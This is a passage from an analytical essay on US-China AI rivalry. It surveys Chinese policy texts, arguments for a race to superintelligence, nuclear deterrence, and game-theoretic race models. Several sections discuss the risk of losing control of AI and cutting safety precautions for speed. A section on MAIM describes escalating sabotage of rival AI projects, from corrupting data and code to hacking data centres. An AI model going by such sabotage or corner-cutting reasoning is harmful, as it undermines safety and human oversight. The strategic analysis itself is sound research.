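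The American chip controls have influenced parts of the plan. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that the government wants to get more use out of the chips it already has. Chinese companies and agencies often run their own small data centres, which leaves scarce AI chips scattered and partly idle. A Chinese state-backed institute estimates that about 28 percent of organisations' computing runs in the cloud, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. The planners therefore want to pool computing power in a national network, move more users to large cloud companies, and stop local officials from building unneeded data centres.

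### What China tells other countries

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) records that Xi introduced the initiative at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before. Chinese officials must have drafted the text before then, but the first controls were already a year old. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase is China's standard term for American sanctions and export controls, although the text does not name the United States.

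Xi was more direct at home. In March 2023 he told delegates to a political meeting that Western countries led by the United States were practising all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The word he used for containment, *ezhi* (遏制), is also the Chinese term for American policy toward the Soviet Union. On this view, the chip controls are an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, and American officials' military reasons for them are a pretext. Jake Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead gave Chinese officials good reason to be suspicious. But the United States never tried to cut off most trade with China, which it had done with the Soviet Union.

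On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Foreign Ministry published its 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) the same day. It calls for governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", use the United Nations as the main channel for making rules, and help poorer countries (the "Global South") with computing, training and open-source software.

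Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In a speech the next day, Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system.

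Xi also criticised governments for "overstretching the national security concept", or *fanhua* (泛化, "generalising") in the Chinese text of the speech. He meant using security as an excuse to restrict ordinary trade. The complaint is less convincing because China had announced its own sweeping controls on rare earths nine months earlier, also on security grounds.

These proposals serve China's interests as well as other countries'. If governments in Asia and Africa build on Chinese open-weight models, Chinese companies gain users and Beijing gains influence over technical standards. The Trump administration wants much the same for American technology. China has also grown more ambitious about setting the rules. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* traces this change through three five-year plans. In 2016 China wanted to "participate in" global economic governance, in 2021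 to participate actively, and in 2026 to "lead" it (引领, *yinling*), partly by proposing rules for AI. The United States and China can still agree, as they did in 2024, when each supported the other's nonbinding resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

### Three Chinese scholars

In January 2022, a Peking University group led by Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known specialists on the United States, published a study of the two countries' rivalry in information technology, AI and aerospace. It concluded that both countries would lose if they separated their technology industries, and that China would probably lose more. The study disappeared from the institute's website within about a week. Its conclusion was awkward for a government that was telling its citizens they could manage without American technology. Since the October 2022 controls, China has had less say over how far the separation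 goes.

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University expects the two countries to dominate a world in which power depends on digital technology. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020), he argued that they would compete mainly over technology and technical standards, and less over territory or ideology than the Soviet Union and the United States did. He is closer to the race model than Wang is, because he sees two dominant powers and thinks a technological advantage matters a great deal. But he expects a long "uneasy peace" in which nuclear weapons keep both sides from war, and he names no invention that would settle the rivalry.

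Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is also at Tsinghua, has worked on safety cooperation. In 2020 she and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, wrote about a dialogue between their institutions on limiting the dangers of military AI, including the idea of putting some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. In Paris in February 2025 she said that bad relations between the two countries were hindering efforts to manage AI's risks. She also defended open-source models, arguing that more people can inspect them for problems.

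Some of this safety work may have reached the leadership. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, traces Xi's description of AI as a "public good" to a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists concerned with AI safety. He may be right, but Chinese officials had for years been calling the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, a public good.

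### "Intelligentized" warfare

The Chinese armed forces divide their modernization into mechanization, "informatization" (linking forces through digital networks) and "intelligentization" (智能化, *zhinenghua*, using AI throughout, from drones to command decisions). The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and warned that China faced "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap between its weapons and those of the leading powers. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the shift to intelligentized warfare is a priority in the 15th Five-Year Plan.

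Chinese officers write about racing more openly than civilian officials do. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) collects many of their statements. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then ran the military's science and technology commission, warned that a force that did not disrupt others would be disrupted itself. A favourite phrase, "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车, *wandao chaoche*), comes from motor racing, where a driver who cannot pass a faster car on the straight may pass it on a curve. These officers hope AI will give China a similar chance to overtake. Some also expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. If they are right, a military with slower AI could lose despite having more weapons, so each side would have to keep up with the other.

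The goal in this writing is victory in battle, so the writing is evidence of a possible arms race in military AI rather than of a race to AGI. It is also partly a case for bigger budgets, as are the warnings from American military suppliers.

The officers are less confident when they discuss details. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. The Chinese writers complained of poor data, weak sensors and networks, and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Many thought China was behind the United States.

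### Public texts and private intentions

A five-year plan is good evidence of what the Chinese government will tell officials, banks and state companies to do. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in DigiChina's forum that major banks began increasing their lending to technology companies as the 2026 plan came out, with some aiming for growth of around 30 percent. The government would not need to redirect bank lending if it only wanted to impress foreigners.

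The texts are much weaker evidence of what leaders privately believe. After the April 2025 Politburo session, specialists read the same short summary and came to different conclusions. Loke thought the government believed it could win by putting AI to use, without racing to AGI. Triolo thought leaders probably regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and he concluded, "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy." Helen Toner of Georgetown noticed that the summary did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. She said the leaders might be omitting these subjects because outsiders would read the summary, or might not be thinking about them much.

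The texts also vary by audience. In 2018 the official English reports of the Politburo session had much less detail than the Chinese ones. Xi speaks of containment and core technologies to domestic audiences, but in Shanghai he used the image of a symphony to describe international cooperation. Both messages can be sincere, since a country may want independence for itself and cooperation with others, but a foreigner who reads only the English speeches misses much of the domestic message.

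Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because ministries, provinces and newspapers copy a phrase once Xi has used it. A hundred documents about "the initiative" may reflect a single decision. Silence is also hard to interpret. Wang Jisi's missing study suggests that some scholars keep unwelcome views to themselves, and a secret AGI programme would not appear in a published plan. Reporters in Washington could compare what Biden's officials said in public with what they said on background, but outsiders have almost no comparable access to the Politburo.

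### Reactions to the American slowdown debate

In September 2026 Chinese officials responded to an American proposal to slow AI down. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 12 September that setting a global pace would "require cooperation with China". He also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the Chinese reaction two days later. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

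The proposal came at a bad time. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. China's Commerce Ministry answered that many companies did this and that the United States wanted a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how China was supposed to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while the United States restricted China's access to the computing power needed to build it.

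The *Global Times* gave American politicians who opposed a slowdown no more credit than it gave supporters of one. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese trade and telecoms specialists who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Many Americans suspect China of the same thing. The containment argument is hard to disprove because its supporters would count either American choice as containment. But Ma had a point about Amodei's terms, under which China would have slowed down while behind and with fewer chips.

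Two days before Qi's article, the same newspaper published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). It cited experts who rejected a "winner-takes-all lens" and argued that the winner of a race would still face AI's risks. Amodei would agree about the risks, but he thinks American restrictions are necessary, while the experts wanted the major AI powers to coordinate without them.

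*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an article on six risks from AI on the same weekend as Amodei's essay. One of the six was a threat to the security of the political regime. The minister wanted China to move faster in building a system to prevent and manage such risks. To address the threat to the regime, the government mainly needs tighter control over the models its own citizens use, which it can impose without any agreement with Washington.

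## The case for treating the two countries as rivals in a race

Chinese policy texts leave it unclear whether Beijing is racing toward superintelligence, but the best argument for the race model does not depend on what Beijing wants today. Its supporters think that two great powers in this position will end up racing even if their leaders would rather not. The argument runs as follows:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to guard its power relative to its rivals.
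2. Advanced AI could greatly change the balance of power between the United States and China.
3. The change could come so fast that the country ahead at the time would gain an advantage the other could not undo.
4. Neither country can count on the other to hold back, because a promise to do so would be hard to check and profitable to break.
5. Therefore each will try to get there first, and a government that declines to compete puts its country's security at risk.

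People who accept this case still disagree about what the US government should do. Some want it to push AI development as fast as possible, while others expect that to provoke an attack.

### Relative power and the security dilemma

The first premise comes from realism, a school of thought in international relations. A person can call the police about a threatening neighbour, but a state has nobody to call, so it relies on its own strength and its allies. If a rival acquires a much better weapon, a state becomes less safe even though its own army has not changed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this idea to AI and conclude that states compete because they need safety, whether or not they wish to dominate. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. His co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had both urged Washington to win the competition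 with China.)

Two states can come into conflict even if neither wants anything from the other. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others respond, the first state feels less safe in turn, and relations worsen even though everyone wanted only security. Jervis called this process the spiral model, according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). The chip controls may be an example. Washington presented them as protection, Beijing saw them as containment, and some Americans then saw China's push for its own chips as preparation for a contest.

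Jervis thought the security dilemma was worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when a state can't tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may create both conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it favours attackers in biology, where an engineered virus could spread faster than anyone could develop a cure. They argue that it also favours those attacking power grids and water systems, whose operators can leave software flaws unrepaired for years. Military preparations may be hard to identify because the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), write that inspectors could check for military use only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial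 secrets.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, guesses in another chapter that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground where better sensors and drones can find them. If so, a country could be somewhat behind in military AI and still feel fairly safe, which would weaken the pressure to race. He and Hendrycks could both be right, since defending against a virus is very different from defending against a column of tanks.

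Power transition theory gives another reason to worry about changes in relative power. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed it in 1958, argued that war is most likely when a rising, dissatisfied country becomes as powerful as the dominant one. Graham Allison popularized a similar idea as the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Historians have disputed his choice of cases. The count is also weak evidence about countries with nuclear weapons, because neither of the two cases since 1945 led to war.

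AI could make such a transition much faster. China needed about four decades of economic growth to become a serious rival to the United States, which gave both governments time to adjust, but an AI breakthrough might give them only a year or two. It could also reverse the roles Allison describes. China is the rising power by most measures, but it would suddenly be in decline if American companies built superintelligence first. A declining state has a motive to fight while it still can, so fear of decline could affect Beijing as much as Washington.

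### How a short lead could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could quickly change the balance of power. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that AI will take over scientific research, including research on AI itself. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, huge numbers of AI copies would work day and night, and superintelligence would arrive about a year after AGI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

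Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how a technological lead could decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

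A lead of months might be enough if it came while AI was speeding up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that each do research at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take one year. Dan Wang estimates that the American lead is six to nine months, which at that speed would equal at least five years of progress at the old pace. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speedup.

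Fearon doubts that better ideas would turn into military power so fast, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until someone has built the factories, trained the units and made thousands of small decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, noting that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used it more systematically in the Second. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would speed up the building, and that the first superintelligences might not need factories at all if they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. The claim about months depends mostly on hacking, because even robot factories would take time to build.

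In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and argued that it could then compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American research. He estimated that China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the entire United States has. His argument could therefore hold even if Beijing has other priorities now, as long as it would change them in time to compete. The risk of theft complicates his argument, because a lead that China can copy is unlikely to be decisive, so he wants the laboratories to tighten their security drastically.

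### Nuclear weapons as a limit on what AI could do

China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none in 1991. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even China's arsenal, by using better sensors to find submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. He argues that nuclear weapons protect a country because it can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy practically every weapon in a first strike or have a nearly perfect defence.

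A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time, with thousands of machines and people working as planned. Nobody could rehearse it, so even a superintelligence could not give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success. The other side could make the task harder with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks.

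Defending against a nuclear attack is also hard, because missiles can change course in flight and a country that doubted its missiles would get through could smuggle bombs into its enemy's ports instead. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders stopped about 99 percent of roughly 300 drones and missiles. If those had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through could each have destroyed a city.

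Fearon concludes that a much larger economy or a better army no longer lets one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country may win if it cares more about what is at stake.

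One reply is that humans cannot know the limits of something far cleverer than they are. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to work out those limits to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be confident about what superintelligence could do, but it does not show that it could disarm China. Fearon adds that if AI could do anything, racing to build it would make little sense, because no country could safely trust its own government with such power.

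Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, offers a reply more damaging to Fearon's conclusion. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, so a government might act on a false fear that its rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. Weapons could also shift power a great deal without cancelling nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. Fearon himself accepts that AI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His objection is strong against the idea that the winner would rule the world, but governments still have good reasons to want better AI than their rivals.

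### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner considers the risk of losing control of AI a reason to get well ahead, though many people who worry about that risk oppose a race. At some point in the rapid phase, developers may need to stop for perhaps six months to check that they can control their systems, or to move much of their computing power from improving AI's abilities to making it safer. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, so it would probably continue despite the risk. An American lead of six to nine months would cover one such pause with little to spare.

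Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan assumes China would wait quietly until it had lost. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly could even help a would-be dictator at home. Aschenbrenner is probably right that a larger lead makes it easier to be cautious. But if pursuing that lead causes China to speed up, the United States could take more risks without gaining any time.

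He does not expect a treaty to provide the time instead. The Americans and Soviets could reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret project could win before the other side noticed. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI researcher, replies in Kreps and colleagues that large AI projects are hard to hide because they need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Inspectors could check that a country had accounted for nearly all of its computing power. No such system exists yet, and Brundage notes that earlier arms control agreements took years to prepare, so his answer applies better to the long run than to a race that might end in a few years.

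### Preventive attack and deterrence by sabotage

A country that is about to lose a race for lasting dominance can attack before it loses. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". Either side could be tempted. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to a rival.

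There is some reassurance in the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They are less sure what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy put the odds of escalation at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it, in which case attacking their laboratories would only hurt China.

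Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the rivalry is real but think a sprint would fail because of this danger. Satellites could easily spot an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. The project would threaten China whether or not the Americans kept control of what they built. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for an AI monopoly, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

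"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious attacks on a rival's AI project. A government would start by spying on the project, then covertly corrupt its data or code, then openly hack the power and cooling of its data centres. If that failed, it might bomb the data centres or threaten something unrelated to AI. The paper argues that burying data centres would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and saboteurs could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that the two governments make clear what each would do at each step, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. Eventually, they might develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

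A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that these threats are not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates after the other side has fired its missiles, but under MAIM it would have to act earlier, on a guess about how close its rival's software was to a breakthrough.

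Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that nobody needs to hit every target, since spoiling one training run might delay the leader by months. Training often goes wrong by accident, which makes sabotage easier to disguise. But sabotage that the victim mistakes for a software fault delays a project without deterring anyone. Recognizable attacks deter better, but governments would be more reluctant to carry them out. MAIM therefore looks more convincing as a warning that a sprint would meet sabotage than as a guarantee that fear of sabotage would prevent one.

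In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing to get through the arrival of AGI safely, however it unfolds, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled forces.

### The military version

Some arguments for competing hard do not depend on superintelligence, or even AGI. Drones, AI that finds targets and software that breaks into enemy networks can decide battles with roughly their present capabilities. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to secure their own supply of drones, since many depend on Chinese manufacturers for parts. They also want countries to use AI in command systems because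 it can sort through battlefield data faster than officers can. Chinese officers who write about "intelligentized" warfare expect similar advantages.

This argument avoids most of the objections to Aschenbrenner's because it does not depend on AI improving itself rapidly or defeating nuclear weapons. A temporary lead could still matter a great deal if a war over Taiwan began while it lasted. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion, because it describes an arms race rather than a race to a finish line, and the best algorithm may not decide an arms race. OpenAI notes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

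Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a military AI race could lead to a "flash war", in which a small AI error sets off attacks and counterattacks before any human can step in. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. They want a person to approve the most serious attacks, but a commander who expects the enemy's systems to fire within seconds will be tempted to skip that step.

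## Game-theoretic models of a two-country race

The case for racing depends heavily on the premise that neither country can count on the other to hold back. Game theory is a way to check this claim about incentives. A researcher writes down what each country can do and how much it values each result, then works out which choices would be stable. Researchers have built about ten such models of AI races since 2013. The models lead to different conclusions about whether two self-interested countries would have to race, mostly because they assume different payoffs.

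### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In this game, the players are two countries, and each has two possible actions, racing or holding back, so there are four possible results. A payoff is a number for how much a country values a result. The two choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice, even if the result is bad for both.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to explain the two games that matter most here. In the example, building a bomb costs a country 1, and a country with a bomb can take 2 from a country without one. Each cell gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

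| | Second country holds back | Second country builds |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| First country builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the second country holds back, the first gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If the second builds, the first gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. Building is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy. Both countries therefore build and get −1, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other.

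Using the bomb is a different game. Suppose a country that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, while its victim loses 5. If both strike, each destroys some of the other's weapons and loses 4.

| | Second country holds fire | Second country strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds fire | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| First country strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Now each country's best reply is to match the other's choice of restraint or attack, so it has reason to strike only if it believes the other side will. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both attack, and both countries prefer the first. This is a coordination game, which writers on AI also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

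In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise of restraint is ineffective without a penalty, because each side gains by breaking it even when certain that the other will keep it. In a coordination game, each side wants to keep the promise if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required depends on the payoffs and can be high.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. The players are development teams, which could be companies or countries, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

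Each team has a random capability between zero and a fixed maximum. The team then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, it does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

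A team that cuts its safety level a little is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. In equilibrium these effects balance, and where they do so depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise that chance by half a percentage point. It would also add half a percentage point to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster, so it gains nothing. Both teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.
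- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. Strong teams can afford caution and weak ones gamble. A reckless team wins only when the other is weak too, and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more care, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. Two closely matched teams therefore give up nearly all their precautions, and the risk is 42 percent.

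Knowing more about the rival makes this race more dangerous, because a team that knows the contest is close also knows that a small sacrifice of safety could decide it. Less hostility lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, the formulas give a risk of 19 percent in the second case and 23 percent in the third. More competitors usually raise the risk, and with five teams it rises from zero to 60 percent in the first case.

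Enmity in this model measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so a leader who is very hostile to China still has low enmity if they would much rather lose to it than risk human extinction. Several later models of a two-country race use separate numbers for the harm from losing and the harm from a disaster.

### Luck and information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), so a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is very high, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and when it is zero, both states are equally likely to win.

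More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Adding luck to the model changes the finding about information. States that know each other's capabilities may drop their precautions if they are close, but have little reason to if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger added when states are close outweighs the safety gained when they are far apart only in very decisive races. In one of their examples, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities once decisiveness falls below 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 (on a scale where full safety lowers a state's score by 1) wins about 65 percent of the time.

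Historical cases illustrate the model. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans knew they were close behind and sped up. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival raced to match it. Countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have mostly joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of competing.

The fourth case is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the rapid American build-up to the earlier fear of being behind. But that fear cannot explain why the United States expanded from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after it had learned the truth. The four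 cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they are a weak test of it because they are few and were chosen as examples.

### RAND's matrix

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the choice to a two-by-two game between countries. They assume that exactly one of the two will develop AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Four numbers set the payoffs:

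- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- B is its value to the second country, which can use the technology later.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example because developers lose control of the AI.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates. It is below one half.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
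|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B | Country 1 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c; Country 2 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | Country 1 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c; Country 2 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose Country 2 keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, Country 1 raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the temptation to accelerate is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Country 1 has to weigh this temptation against the cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller.

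If Country 2 accelerates, both countries bear c whether or not Country 1 also accelerates. Accelerating then improves Country 1's chances without adding to c, so in this model acceleration is the best reply to acceleration, however high c is.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the temptation is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Country 1's payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
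| Only Country 1 accelerates | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Only Country 2 accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating than by staying cautious, whether its rival is cautious (6.6 versus 6) or also accelerates (5 versus 3.4), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 2, caution is the better response to a cautious rival (6 versus 5.6), so mutual restraint becomes stable.

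But when c is 2, Country 1 gains only 0.4 from restraint if Country 2 is also cautious, and loses 1.6 if Country 2 accelerates. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if Country 1 is more than 80 percent sure that Country 2 will hold back. In general, the required confidence is the temptation divided by c, so it falls to 20 percent when c is 8. When c is only slightly larger than the temptation, the required confidence is close to 100 percent, and mutual acceleration is almost as hard to escape in a coordination game as in a prisoner's dilemma.

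### Choosing again and again

Governments can revise their choices, and repetition can change the result. Repetition does not help if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. If the end is uncertain, each can threaten to punish the other later for cheating.

Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives, with a fixed chance of arrival each time. In one version, both keep to the baseline until either cheats, and then both accelerate for good (a strategy known as "grim trigger"). Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with c = 1, and suppose that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round. A country that cheats is more likely to win only until its rival responds, so the expected gain from cheating falls from 1.6 to 0.16. The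 cheater also takes on the full loss of 1, because both countries will be racing when AGI arrives. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off, and would do so unless AGI had more than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving in a single round.

A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Faster detection shortens the rounds, which makes restraint easier. If a breakthrough could come within weeks and detection took a year, the threat of punishment would do little to deter cheating.

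This calculation leaves out what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, and including those earnings can reverse the result. With a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in any round, the countries can expect about nine rounds before it does. If each earned only 0.1 more per round when both raced than when both held back, racing would bring in an extra 0.9, and the agreement would fail. Companies usually make more money when they release better models sooner, so commercial returns could break an agreement even if the fear of losing the race would not.

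*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Suppose that racing raises each player's profits by 10 percent a year and that safety research moves half as fast as the racers. Keeping pace with safety research would reduce each player's profit growth to 5 percent a year, so both would prefer it to racing if getting ahead of safety research carried an annual risk of disaster above 5 percent.

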